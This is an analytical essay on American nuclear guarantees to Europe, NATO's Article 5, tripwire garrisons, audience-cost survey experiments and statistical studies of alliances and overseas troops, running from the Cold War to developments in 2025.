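Britain answered doubts about the American guarantee by describing its own nuclear force as a "second centre of decision". Even if Moscow wrongly believed that Washington would stand aside, it would still have to guess what London would do. The argument has some force if taken literally. If the Soviets put the chance of an American response at 5% and of an independent British one at 2%, the chance of at least one would be about 7%. But it is hard to imagine Britain destroying itself for West Germany after the United States had declined to. Freedman calls the claim contrived and thinks its real purpose was to let Britain keep its own weapons without insulting its ally. The 1962 agreement under which Britain bought American missiles assigned them to NATO except when "supreme national interests" were at stake, as they would be in any conceivable nuclear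 war.

### Healey's percentages

Denis Healey, the British defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, wrote in his memoirs that it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

The smaller number, 5%, is plausible. In the formula from the first section, a threshold of 5% means the attacker would lose nineteen times as much from a response as it could gain without one, and a nuclear war could easily be that bad. The larger number is stranger, because an ally that agreed with Healey that 5% would deter the Russians ought to feel safe at 5% too.

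European governments had reason to want a stronger American promise because nobody knew how likely American retaliation had to be to deter Soviet leaders. Suppose a government thought a 5% chance of retaliation would probably be enough, but saw one chance in ten that Soviet leaders were reckless enough to need 50%. An American promise with 6% credibility would then leave a 10% chance that deterrence would fail when it was needed. European ministers also had to defend the arrangement to voters, who might not accept a promise that the Americans would probably break, even if Soviet leaders could not be sure they would break it.

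A more credible guarantee could not have fully satisfied the Europeans, because they wanted different things before and after an attack. Before one, they wanted Moscow to be certain that attacking would mean nuclear war. Once Soviet tanks had crossed the border, they would have had reason to avoid that war, because much of it would have been fought in their own countries. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman 2016) argues that Healey's ratio no longer holds. Even for the Cold War, the ratio is better read as a remark about alliance politics than as an estimate.

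Healey also helped to write the strategy that replaced massive retaliation, and he described the negotiations in GBH Openvault's *Interview with Denis Healey* (1987). Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted to defend Europe without nuclear weapons, while the West Germans wanted to keep massive retaliation. Healey's compromise was that NATO would fight with conventional weapons until it was in danger of being overrun, and then use nuclear weapons in stages, giving the Russians a chance to stop at each one. The allies adopted this in 1967 as "flexible response". Freedman notes that the name confirmed only that NATO would respond flexibly. The West Germans could still hope that escalation would come early, while the Americans could hope that it would come late or never.

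The compromise then created a demand for more weapons. In the transcript published by GBH Openvault, Healey recalled that NATO officials took the ladder of escalation very seriously and decided that it lacked land-based missiles in Western Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. They wanted these missiles whether or not the Soviets deployed a new missile of their own, the SS-20. Politicians could justify them to the public only as an answer to the SS-20, so when Moscow agreed in 1987 to scrap such missiles on both sides, the politicians got what they had asked for and the officials were very unhappy. If a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, the new missiles served mainly to reassure the people who had designed the ladder of escalation.

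### What Article 5 requires

NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* does not mention nuclear weapons. Under Article 5, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then assist the victim at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Because each member decides how to help, it could send an army, or send only ammunition and claim to have complied. Article 11 adds that members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, which protected the power of Congress to declare war. Since 1969 any member has been able to leave on one year's notice.

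The allies also have to judge whether an armed attack has taken place. CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* treats this as a vote of all the members, though the treaty sets no voting procedure. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their first collective measures included sending surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies, and no one called that a breach of the treaty.

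All of this supports Reiter, who finds the same kind of loophole in every alliance treaty since 1945. He also finds no clear violation of any of them, given their flexible wording, but this proves less than it seems to because a promise that allows almost any response is very hard to break. Reiter argues that alliances deter chiefly by making armies stronger through joint planning and training in peacetime, and that leaders who want to bind themselves more tightly do so through carefully limited statements.

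Article 6, however, extends the guarantee to members' forces in Europe, including places where they had occupation troops in 1949. It therefore covered the American garrisons in West Germany and West Berlin years before West Germany joined the alliance. An attack that killed those soldiers would have been an attack on the United States under the treaty as well as in fact, and Washington could hardly have argued that no armed attack had occurred.

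Kennedy told de Gaulle that an attack on Europe would automatically be an attack on the United States. This seems to contradict Reiter's claim that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent troops to Europe for reasons other than tying their own hands. The remark is weak evidence about motives, since Kennedy was describing deployments that mostly predated him to an ally he badly wanted to reassure. It is better evidence of what he thought would happen if Europe were attacked. However, he did not say that a nuclear response would be automatic, and he went on to explain that he was trying to make it less automatic.

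Reiter and Schelling disagree much less if the decision to fight is treated separately from the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with several hundred thousand soldiers and their families in West Germany could hardly have stayed out of a war there, whatever Article 5 allowed. De Gaulle did not seriously dispute this, but he doubted that the president would go on to use nuclear weapons. Reiter is right that nothing bound the president to do so. The treaty did not address nuclear use, the United States kept its veto over the shared bombs, and flexible response set no point at which escalation had to start. The warheads near the front made escalation more likely without obliging anyone to order it.

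### What the guarantee can take credit for

It is easy to explain why the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe without invoking the nuclear guarantee. The war against Germany had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and leaders on both sides who had lived through it would have been cautious in any case. The dividing line in Europe was clear, and what Moscow most wanted was already on its side. Freedman describes a general lack of momentum towards war and says the more plausible scenarios began with a revolt inside the Soviet bloc, because planners could not think of a convincing reason for a surprise attack.

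Soviet military plans do not show whether anyone in Moscow wanted a war. A Czechoslovak plan from 1964, which historians published after the Cold War, called for Warsaw Pact troops to use nuclear weapons freely and reach Lyon in about nine days, but it was a plan for responding to a NATO attack. It shows that the armies were ready to conquer Western Europe if war came.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia, which broke with Stalin in 1948, or neutral Austria, Finland and Sweden, although all four were outside NATO and had no American nuclear guarantee. It did invade Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but to keep control of its own allies. The survival of the four countries is weak evidence against the idea that only the guarantee prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. An attack on Austria or Yugoslavia might have spread to NATO countries, so the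 guarantee may have partly protected these states too. They were also less valuable targets than West Germany.

However, leaders who faced a real possibility of nuclear war seem to have been terrified of it, and Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin is an example. Without nuclear weapons, the conventional balance might have revived hopes of a quick victory, which had tempted aggressors before. Freedman also argues that the immediate fear of the early years gave way to a general deterrence so habitual that he calls it "internalized". If he is right, the guarantee may have had most of its effect before about 1962, when Soviet aims were least certain, and the later decades of peace are little evidence of whether anyone still believed in it.

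The best-supported conclusion is that the American commitment to fight kept Soviet leaders from counting on a short war with few losses in Western Europe, and that nuclear weapons made a long war too terrible to contemplate. A much weaker nuclear promise might have deterred them equally well, since the actual one was already weak. It's harder to argue that the alliance itself was unnecessary, because without it a Soviet leader could have hoped to fight one European country at a time.

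### Accidents and other costs

The guarantee cost European governments little because the United States paid for most of it. If it had failed, West Germans would have suffered most. In 1955 a NATO air exercise called Carte Blanche simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, most of them in Germany. The umpires estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died, without counting the effects of fallout.

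Some of the danger was present in peacetime. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft that were ready to take off, guarded by a single American sentry. Soon afterwards the United States began fitting coded locks to its weapons in Europe. It also kept part of its bomber force in the air at all times. According to Slantchev, in a crisis the crews would fly to points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless explicitly ordered to attack, so that a broken radio would not start a war. This precaution did not protect against crashes. In January 1966 a bomber collided with its tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium across the fields.

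The acceptable accident risk depends on how likely a Soviet attack would have been without the guarantee. If a nuclear war is ten times as bad as losing Western Europe, as assumed earlier, and the warheads and alerts added a 0.1% chance of accidental nuclear war each year, the guarantee had to reduce the yearly chance of conquest by at least one percentage point to be worth having. It seems likely that it did so in the early 1950s, when Western governments knew little about Soviet intentions and Stalin had just approved the invasion of South Korea. This is much less clear for the 1970s, when relations between the two sides had become more stable. Yet NATO still had thousands of warheads in Europe then, partly because withdrawing them would have upset the allies.

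A less dramatic drawback of the nuclear guarantee still affects Europe. Because threatening retaliation cost so much less than maintaining forces able to stop an invasion, European governments could put off building the forces that would have made them less dependent on the guarantee.

### The guarantee since 2025

Few of the old weapons remain in Europe. Freedman counted up to 200 American bombs there in 2013, and Germany hosts about 20 of them, which German pilots would deliver if Washington agreed. The main doubt about the guarantee has also changed. De Gaulle feared that an American president would care more for American cities than for European ones. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, European governments have also had to ask whether he would want to fight for Europe.

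In February 2025 Trump said that he supported Article 5, adding, "I don't think we're going to have any reason for it." A European commissioner has recalled him telling the president of the European Commission in 2020 that the United States would never come to Europe's help. On his way to the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, he told reporters that Article 5 had numerous definitions. The text can be read in more than one way, but earlier presidents had taken care to speak as though it could not. European leaders have mostly responded by saying that they are reassured. Freedman thinks they are not much reassured, but do not want to encourage Trump to believe that he could abandon them safely.

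Western European governments have begun to hedge against the loss of American nuclear protection. In March 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be the German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain on supplementing the American nuclear shield. President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on how French weapons might protect other European countries, while insisting that only a French president could decide to use them. That July the French and British governments declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Like Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the declaration did not specify what the response would be.

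France and Britain have about 515 warheads between them, against almost 4,400 for Russia and about 3,700 for the United States. Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang, argue that this is too few to protect allies, and that both countries would have strong reasons to stay out of a nuclear war in eastern Europe. Freedman replies that a small force could still do Russia catastrophic damage, and that for now it only has to add to the American deterrent, not replace it. His answer is convincing as long as the Americans stay. If they left, the French would face the question de Gaulle once raised about American protection of Paris, and would have to decide whether to risk their own cities for Warsaw. Geography would help them somewhat, as de Gaulle told Kennedy it would.

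Britain's position is more awkward because American facilities maintain its missiles. Freedman estimates that Britain would run into difficulties about six months after a break with Washington. He warned that buying American F-35A aircraft to carry American bombs would make Britain more dependent on the United States. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve of the aircraft.

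Freedman mainly advises spending on conventional forces, so that Europe never has to consider using nuclear weapons first. The allies promised at The Hague to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. *Shields and Spears* (2026), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes European forces as slow to adapt so far and mostly busy filling gaps that existed before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Meanwhile, the American security strategy of 2025 turned towards defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere.

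## Whether soldiers' deaths force a government to fight

A tripwire force is far smaller than the American army in West Germany was, so its value depends much more on how people at home react when its soldiers die. Schelling assumed that the deaths would force their government to fight. Political scientists have only recently begun to test this directly, by asking the public about hypothetical attacks, and they have found weaker reactions than he seems to have expected.

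### Revenge and reputation

Schelling wrote of pride, honour and reputation almost as if they were one motive. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a preprint by the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, distinguishes two motives. Voters may want revenge for the killings, or they may worry about their country's reputation, because other adversaries may stop believing its promises if it leaves the deaths unanswered. Either motive could explain why deaths at the start of a conflict might increase support for fighting, even though deaths during a war tend to reduce it.

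A president can more easily avoid defending an ally if soldiers' deaths make voters want revenge than if they make voters worry about reputation. If an air strike kills the general who ordered the attack, many voters may feel that justice has been done, even though the invader still holds the country. Voters who care about reputation should be harder to satisfy, because the promise was to defend the ally.

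In two survey experiments by Musgrave and Ward, hypothetical attacks on troops overseas only modestly increased Americans' support for escalation, and the pattern of answers fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. Their later article, *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), used a vignette experiment and a conjoint experiment. In a vignette experiment, people read a short account of a crisis in which researchers vary one or two details at random, such as whether American troops have come under attack. A conjoint experiment varies many features of the crisis at once, so researchers can compare how much each one matters. Depending on the scenario, the effect of an attack on American troops was small, confined to certain circumstances or absent. Musgrave and Ward concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

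The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went too far in presenting this research as showing that a key feature of American foreign policy is misguided. The recommendation in the 2021 preprint was only to temper confident claims about tripwires until there is more evidence. A weak effect on public opinion can also still matter to a president who is close to a decision.

### Punishing a leader who backs down

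Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, studied the penalty for breaking a promise. American respondents read that one country had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing, while in others he said from the start that the United States would stay out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and higher still when respondents read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting.

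Tomz's result is compatible with Musgrave and Ward's, though it looks more favourable to tripwires. Tomz measured anger at a president who broke his word, while Musgrave and Ward measured support for escalation. A voter can blame a president for losing 20 soldiers over a promise he did not keep and still not want a war. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people punish empty threats because they care about their country's reputation or their leader's. If so, a garrison may bind a government best when its leader has also made a public promise, because voters would then have reason to worry about reputation after an attack as well as to want revenge.

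Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs among the British Public*, ran a similar experiment in Britain. In one scenario, a terrorist group had captured British soldiers, and the prime minister threatened to act but did not. Respondents disapproved more when they read that four British combat pilots had died. But Davies and Johns found that a prime minister could not increase disapproval of backing down just by escalating further. A limited use of force tended to reduce disapproval, because voters saw it as more consistent than making a threat and doing nothing.

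This is awkward for tripwire theory because a prime minister who lost a garrison might bomb a few targets, declare the deaths answered and leave the ally's territory in enemy hands. Tomz, by contrast, found that the penalty for backing down grew with the level of escalation. The difference may come from the scenarios, since Davies and Johns found that the type of crisis strongly affected people's reactions, and a hostage crisis has little in common with an invasion. Both studies found stronger disapproval among politically active or engaged people, so a leader might feel more pressure than the average answer suggests.

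### The political cost of fighting

A penalty for backing down forces a leader to fight only if the penalty for fighting is smaller. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not make this comparison. In two large survey experiments, they measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war, so that the outcomes could be compared.

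In an example from the first section, a leader would be 15 units better off giving way than fighting. If the deaths of a small garrison make giving way 10 units worse, she still prefers it by 5. If she has also made a public pledge, and breaking it would make giving way another 8 units worse, she fights. With these invented figures, it takes both the garrison and the pledge to make her fight. That would fit the contrast between West Berlin, where the garrison backed a well-known public commitment, and South Korea in 1950, where the advisers did not.

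A leader may also have promised to stay out of a conflict. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters value consistency, they should also punish a leader who breaks that promise. Franklin Roosevelt had this problem in 1941 because he had told American parents during his 1940 election campaign that their sons would not be sent into foreign wars. To bring such a leader into a war, soldiers' deaths have to outweigh the promise to stay out.

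Voters may also think about the soldiers who would die next. *Losing on the Home Front* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2023) used surveys from 2007 to 2011 of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, and compared answers according to whether the respondent's country had recently lost soldiers. Combat deaths increased newspaper coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal, while deaths in accidents had no discernible effect on support for the war. When a major sports match pushed the war out of the news, combat deaths did not change people's views. In a separate experiment in 2020, reminding Americans of their country's battlefield deaths sharply increased support for leaving Afghanistan.

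By then the war in Afghanistan was years old, and its aims had become hard to explain. The results are of little use for predicting how the public would react on the first day of an invasion, but they bear on what would follow. If the attacker has already taken the ally's territory, the defender must fight a long and costly campaign to win it back, and the public might turn against the campaign before it succeeds. A tripwire could then bring a government into a war without keeping it there. Maxey (2025) gives some reason to doubt that Americans would refuse to fight from the outset, since they grew weary of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan but not of using force in general.

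Fetzer and colleagues also found that the deaths of other countries' soldiers had a weaker effect than the deaths of a country's own. If anger after a first attack works the same way, a multinational garrison will commit each government to fight mainly when its own soldiers are killed. Fifty Americans in a battalion of a thousand Europeans might do little to commit Washington if the attacker killed only Europeans.

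### Deaths with and without a wider war

Reiter and other critics of tripwires point to three occasions when Americans died and no wider intervention followed: the attacks on American destroyers in 1941 and the losses in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. The table lists these alongside three cases in which a president did use force.

| Attack | American deaths | What the president did next |
|---|---|---|
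| German submarines torpedo two destroyers in the Atlantic, October 1941 | 126 | Continued to escort convoys but did not ask for war |
| Viet Cong guerrillas attack a base at Pleiku, South Vietnam, February 1965 | 8 | Bombed North Vietnam within a day and sent combat troops the next month |
| A truck bomb destroys the marine barracks in Beirut, October 1983 | 241 | Moved the marines to ships offshore in February 1984 |
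| Panamanian soldiers shoot a marine officer, December 1989 | 1 | Invaded Panama four days later |
| Somali militiamen fight American troops in Mogadishu, October 1993 | 18 | Sent reinforcements but withdrew the force by the following March |
| A militia drone hits a base in Jordan, January 2024 | 3 | Bombed Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria |

The president's existing aims explain what happened next much better than the number of deaths does. George H. W. Bush had wanted to remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, for months. Lyndon Johnson's advisers were already recommending air strikes on North Vietnam before the attack on Pleiku. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later compared such attacks to streetcars, meaning that if the government had not acted on one attack, another would have come along. In both cases the deaths gave the president an occasion to do something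 he was already considering, whereas a tripwire is supposed to force a reluctant government to act.

Beirut and Mogadishu are not much better evidence for the critics, because Schelling's argument depended on soldiers having no graceful way to leave, and the troops in both places had one. They were peacekeepers in countries where the United States had little at stake, and it was unclear whom a larger war would be against. Neither garrison was in the path of an army trying to conquer an ally, and withdrawing ended the danger to American soldiers without breaking a defence treaty.

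The Atlantic in 1941 is a closer parallel, because Germany was a powerful state and Roosevelt was openly helping Britain. He had ordered the navy to shoot at German submarines on sight, and in November Congress loosened the neutrality laws. Even so, the sailors' deaths produced no great public demand for war, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. But Roosevelt had signed no treaty to defend Britain, and the sailors died escorting supplies at sea, where a loss did not mean that a country had fallen. The episode is strong evidence that military deaths do not automatically lead to war, but weaker evidence against relying on a garrison stationed on an ally's soil and backed by a public promise.

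The best American example of deaths pushing a reluctant president into war is the explosion of the battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour in February 1898, which killed about 260 men. Many Americans blamed Spain, although the explosion was probably an accident. President McKinley had hoped to avoid a war over Cuba, but two months later he asked Congress for authority to use force. He had other reasons, including the failure of negotiations with Spain, so anger over the deaths only partly explains his decision. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 led to an almost unanimous vote for war within a day, but it killed some 2,400 people on American territory, so it is weak evidence of how a government would react to the loss of a small garrison abroad.

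An attacker may also capture a garrison without killing anyone. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, it ordered its troops to avoid British casualties, and the small force of Royal Marines surrendered without losing anyone. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands anyway. The marines' capture was humiliating, but Britain was defending its own territory and people, as the United States would be if it defended California in Schelling's comparison. When the garrison is on an ally's territory, where the commitment is weaker, capturing it without deaths might remove much of the pressure to respond.

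### Whether small garrisons reassure allies

Tripwires are also supposed to reassure the countries that host them. In "Trivial Tripwires?", Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg compared four kinds of support: tripwires, larger fighting forces, short-term demonstrations such as exercises, and forces offshore. They relied largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. According to Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, they found that fighting forces stationed in the country, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment, make allies feel safest.

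In an earlier essay, *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) explained why token forces might not reassure an ally. Allies could doubt America's ability to beat the Russians as well as its willingness to try. They might also fear that the White House would withdraw a tripwire force in a crisis or not respond to its losses. The essay recommended drones and ship-based missiles, which a president would have less reason to withdraw because they put few Americans at risk.

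A president might find it easy to let an enemy destroy unmanned aircraft, because losing them costs money but is unlikely to make voters demand a war. A former Estonian defence official told Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg that advanced weapons make a tripwire force more effective, which suggests using the two together.

Mastro argues that a deployment is a tripwire because of the risk to its soldiers, whatever their number. This is a useful correction for Asia, where Chinese missiles could kill thousands of Americans at a large base. She also points out that the strength of a deployment depends on the enemy it faces, so experts in Europe cannot tell us what would reassure Japan or Taiwan.

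Ordinary citizens may be easier to reassure than experts. Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig used observational data and a survey experiment to study people in countries that host American forces. Both conventional and nuclear deployments made people feel less need for defence. This reassures an ally, but it could also lead the ally to spend less on its own army, and it is not evidence that the adversary is deterred.

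### What the adversary has to believe

*Bringing the Public Back In*, a conference paper, argues that survey experiments tend to exaggerate effects because respondents receive unrealistically little information. Someone who reads a paragraph about a crisis will notice that it mentions dead soldiers, but in a real crisis the same person would also hear from party leaders, generals and foreign governments. This criticism suggests that the weak effects Musgrave and Ward found would be even weaker in practice. But a survey paragraph also leaves out photographs of the dead and interviews with their families, so the experiment could instead understate the effects.

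Historical cases cannot easily show whether voters punish leaders who back down, because leaders try to avoid situations in which they would be punished. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) explains that if the penalty were large enough to see, leaders would anticipate it and never back down. The rarity of punished leaders is therefore weak evidence that voters would not punish a leader for backing down, though Gleditsch thought it should worry believers in audience costs.

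*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs from its conduct in disputes, using a model in which leaders look ahead. It finds that higher audience costs make a country more likely to start disputes, since it expects its opponent to back down. They also discourage opponents from starting disputes, and on balance the world becomes more peaceful. This result depends on the assumption that leaders reason this way, but it suggests that binding a government may make it bolder.

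Surveys also question the public rather than the people who would decide whether to fight. A president deciding whether to respond to an attack would have secret intelligence and a few hours to decide, and might face a nuclear-armed opponent. He would have to guess what voters would think after weeks of fighting, and he could influence their views by what he said on the first evening. A small average change in the public's answers cannot be converted into a probability that he would fight.

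Deterrence depends on the adversary's estimate of that probability, which may be wrong. Suppose an attacker will hold back if it thinks the chance of a response is above 10%. A weak tripwire is enough to prevent the attack if it raises that estimate from 8% to 12%, but a rise from 2% to 6%, or from 30% to 34%, would not change the attacker's decision. A survey of Americans cannot show what the adversary's estimate was before the garrison was deployed, or whether the adversary believes Americans are vengeful, timid or easily led.

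In June 1941 Hitler ordered his navy to avoid incidents with American ships while he was fighting the Soviet Union. He evidently thought that killing American sailors might bring the United States into the war sooner than he wanted. When American sailors did die that autumn, most Americans still opposed declaring war on Germany. But the sailors' presence at sea had already made Hitler more cautious for months, because he expected a stronger reaction than the one that came.

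## Statistical studies of alliances and troops abroad

Political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of countries over decades or centuries to find out whether a garrison or a treaty stops an adversary from attacking. Surveys cannot answer this question, because they can show only how voters think they would react to an attack. The comparisons include far more cases than Berlin and Korea alone. Their weakness is that governments choose which countries to protect for reasons that also affect the risk of war.

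### American troops and the frequency of conflict

The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American armed forces, has published two large studies of troops abroad. In *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues (2017) found that interstate wars were less likely where more American troops were nearby. Allies with American troops nearby also started fewer disputes. But threats and shows of force were more common, and countries that hosted many American troops faced more serious disputes with America's potential adversaries, though these stopped short of war.

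The Cato Institute welcomed the study as support for its view that overseas bases can do harm, and noted that the researchers could not establish causation. That limit also applies to the findings Cato liked, such as the finding that the United States started more disputes when it had troops abroad. Bases may draw Washington into local quarrels, as Cato believes, or Washington may put troops near countries it already expects to fight. O'Mahony and colleagues raised both possibilities.

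Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, asked which kinds of forces deter. They separated heavy ground forces, such as tank and artillery units, from light infantry and airborne troops, and also counted air defence units, aircraft and carriers. Each observation covers one country's conduct towards another in one year, so North Korea's conduct towards the South in 1968 is one observation and the South's towards the North is another. The data cover 1950 to 2010 and contain 66,602 observations, of which 2,003 include a militarised dispute and only 115 a war.

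The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a dispute change with the American forces present the year before. They controlled for factors such as the military balance, territorial claims and alliances, and left out forces that were already fighting. They counted troops in the defended country separately from troops nearby, and gave nearby troops less weight the longer they would take to arrive.

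The clearest result was that high-intensity disputes, in which a state used force, were less likely when heavy ground forces were nearby. In an average year, a pair of countries had about a 3% chance of such a dispute. With the equivalent of about 100,000 heavy troops nearby, the chance was about half that. If these rates held for 20 years, the chance of at least one such dispute would fall from about 46% to 26%. Wars were also less likely, but this estimate is much less certain because the data include so few wars.

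This finding does not fit the logic of a tripwire very well. Soldiers in a neighbouring country would not be among the first to die in an invasion, so their deaths could not draw their government into the war. But they could arrive in time to fight. A large army in the region may also show that Washington cares about it, but nearby light forces, unlike heavy ones, had no clear deterrent effect, which suggests that fighting strength matters.

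The result depends heavily on Cold War Europe, where the United States kept most of its heavy forces. Western Europe may have been peaceful for reasons the model leaves out, such as the clear dividing line between the two blocs. In a sample limited to likely American adversaries, the estimated effect of nearby heavy forces on serious disputes was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That sample had only 3,229 observations, so this estimate does not refute the main result. But these are the countries the troops are supposed to deter, and it is disappointing that the effect is not clearer among them.

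When researchers test so many kinds of force, locations and levels of conflict, some results will look convincing by chance. In one model, nearby aircraft carriers were associated with more wars, and the result was statistically significant. Frederick and colleagues attributed this to coincidences, such as American carriers being near China around the time of its war with India in 1962. They checked their other findings for the same problem. However, the US Army sponsored the study, and its clearest finding favoured heavy ground forces.

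### Why the tripwire models do not test tripwires

The 2020 study includes "tripwire models", which record only whether the defended country hosted at least one battalion (a unit of several hundred soldiers), regardless of the force's total size. The table converts their estimates into odds relative to a country without such a force.

| At least one battalion in the country | Odds of a low-intensity dispute | Odds of a high-intensity dispute |
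|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces | 2.6 times as high | About a quarter as high |
| Light ground forces | 2.1 times as high | 1.8 times as high (weak evidence) |

The model treats a country with one tank battalion the same as a country with a whole army. The deterrent effect it estimates for heavy troops inside the defended country comes largely from West Germany, which hosted an enormous American force. The top row therefore doesn't show that one battalion prevents most serious attacks, and the estimate is little evidence about any force too small to affect the local balance of power.

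The bottom row is also weak evidence that small garrisons provoke attacks. The link between light forces and disputes comes almost entirely from Japan, which hosted many light troops and was a frequent target of Soviet and North Korean threats. Japan might have faced those threats even without American troops there. Some of the low-intensity disputes that coincided with heavy forces involved Serbia and the American troops in Kosovo, another unusual case.

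A proper test of tripwire forces would compare countries that host a few hundred foreign soldiers with similar countries that host none, excluding those that host large armies. It would also have to account for whether the country that sent the soldiers had publicly promised to defend the host.

The researchers also set out to study troop withdrawals, which might have helped explain why Stalin approved an invasion after the Americans left Korea. But their detailed table for withdrawals repeats the figures from the previous table.

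### How selection can hide or invent an effect

An invented example shows how much the choice of countries matters. Suppose 100 threatened countries each have a 20% chance of attack over a decade, and 100 safe ones each have a 2% chance. A great power guarantees 100 of the 200.

First, suppose that a guarantee halves the risk of attack, and that the great power gives 70 guarantees to threatened countries and 30 to safe ones. The guaranteed countries then have an average risk of 7.3%. The other 100 countries, 30 threatened and 70 safe, have an average risk of 7.4%. The guarantees prevent about seven attacks, but comparing the two averages makes them appear to have almost no effect.

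Suppose that a guarantee has no effect, and that the great power avoids trouble by guaranteeing 70 safe countries and 30 threatened ones.

| | Average risk with a guarantee | Average risk without one | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most guarantees go to threatened countries | 7.3% | 7.4% | Almost none | Halves the risk |
| Most guarantees go to safe countries | 7.4% | 14.6% | Halves the risk | None |

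If researchers knew which countries were threatened, they could solve this problem by comparing only those countries with each other. In the first row, they would get the right answer, a risk of 10% with a guarantee and 20% without one. But they have to estimate which countries were threatened, and they will make mistakes. If they put one country in five in the wrong group, the countries they label as threatened will have an average risk of 9.1% with a guarantee and 13.4% without one. The guarantee will then seem to cut the risk by about a third, when it really cuts it by half.

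Frederick and colleagues tried to correct for selection by estimating which countries were likely to host large American forces. Countries that scored higher on a scale of external threat were more likely to host them, as in the first row of the table. But so were richer countries, which may have been safer for other reasons. An alliance with the United States more than tripled the odds of hosting them. The bias could therefore run in either direction. The researchers adjusted their main estimates for these tendencies but acknowledged that doing so could introduce other errors. Their threat scale was based on factors such as past disputes and territorial claims, and could not include governments' private fears.

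### Sending troops during a crisis

Selection is a greater problem for troops sent after a crisis has begun. Frederick and colleagues found roughly two dozen crises between 1946 and 2015 in which the United States rushed forces to support a threatened country. Little more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all international crises. None of the crises in which the United States sent ground troops escalated that far.

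These figures rest on too few cases for the researchers to correct for selection, as they had for permanent deployments. Ground troops take time to arrive, so the United States could usually send them only where it already had bases and where the adversary had not yet attacked. An attacker planning a fait accompli would try to strike before they arrived. The crises in which American troops arrived before the fighting may therefore have been less dangerous from the start.

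In 1994 the United States sent forces to the Persian Gulf during a crisis with Iraq, and the surviving Iraqi records give some idea of why such deployments might work. Saddam Hussein's government seems to have been especially afraid of ground troops because, unlike air strikes, they could overthrow it. This fear has little to do with how Americans would react if the troops were killed.

Countries that received American troops in a crisis were no more likely than others to achieve their aims. This fits Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence, since the troops seem to have helped preserve the status quo without making the adversary give anything up.

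### The dispute over defence pacts

There are many more alliances than American garrisons, and the records go back to 1815, but researchers disagree more about what the records show, partly because treaties promise different things. In an influential 2003 article, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds studied disputes from 1816 to 1944 and separated alliances by their terms. States were less likely to challenge a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start a dispute when their own allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. Earlier studies that grouped all these treaties together could easily have missed both effects.

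Leeds and Jesse Johnson then extended the analysis to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a summary of their research, reports that countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding matters because an ally that feels protected might become reckless, as Chiang Kai-shek did over Quemoy. It agrees with RAND's finding that allies with American troops nearby started fewer disputes. However, cautious countries may find it easier to obtain allies.

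The result depends on which pacts researchers count. Johnson and Leeds excluded pacts that did not apply to the particular challenger. They also excluded secret treaties, because an adversary cannot be deterred by a promise it does not know about. Williams's *Alliances and War*, a recent chapter of an online textbook, used a simpler test on data from 1816 to 2014. It checked only whether the target had a defence pact with any country other than the challenger, and found no significant relationship with attacks. Williams suspects that this measure was too blunt. Johnson and Leeds's exclusions are sensible, but it is not reassuring that the effect disappears with a simpler measure.

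Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, compared how often countries were in conflict before and after forming an alliance. They looked at ten-year periods, with the alliance formed in the fifth year. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* summarises their findings as evidence that alliances do not prevent war.

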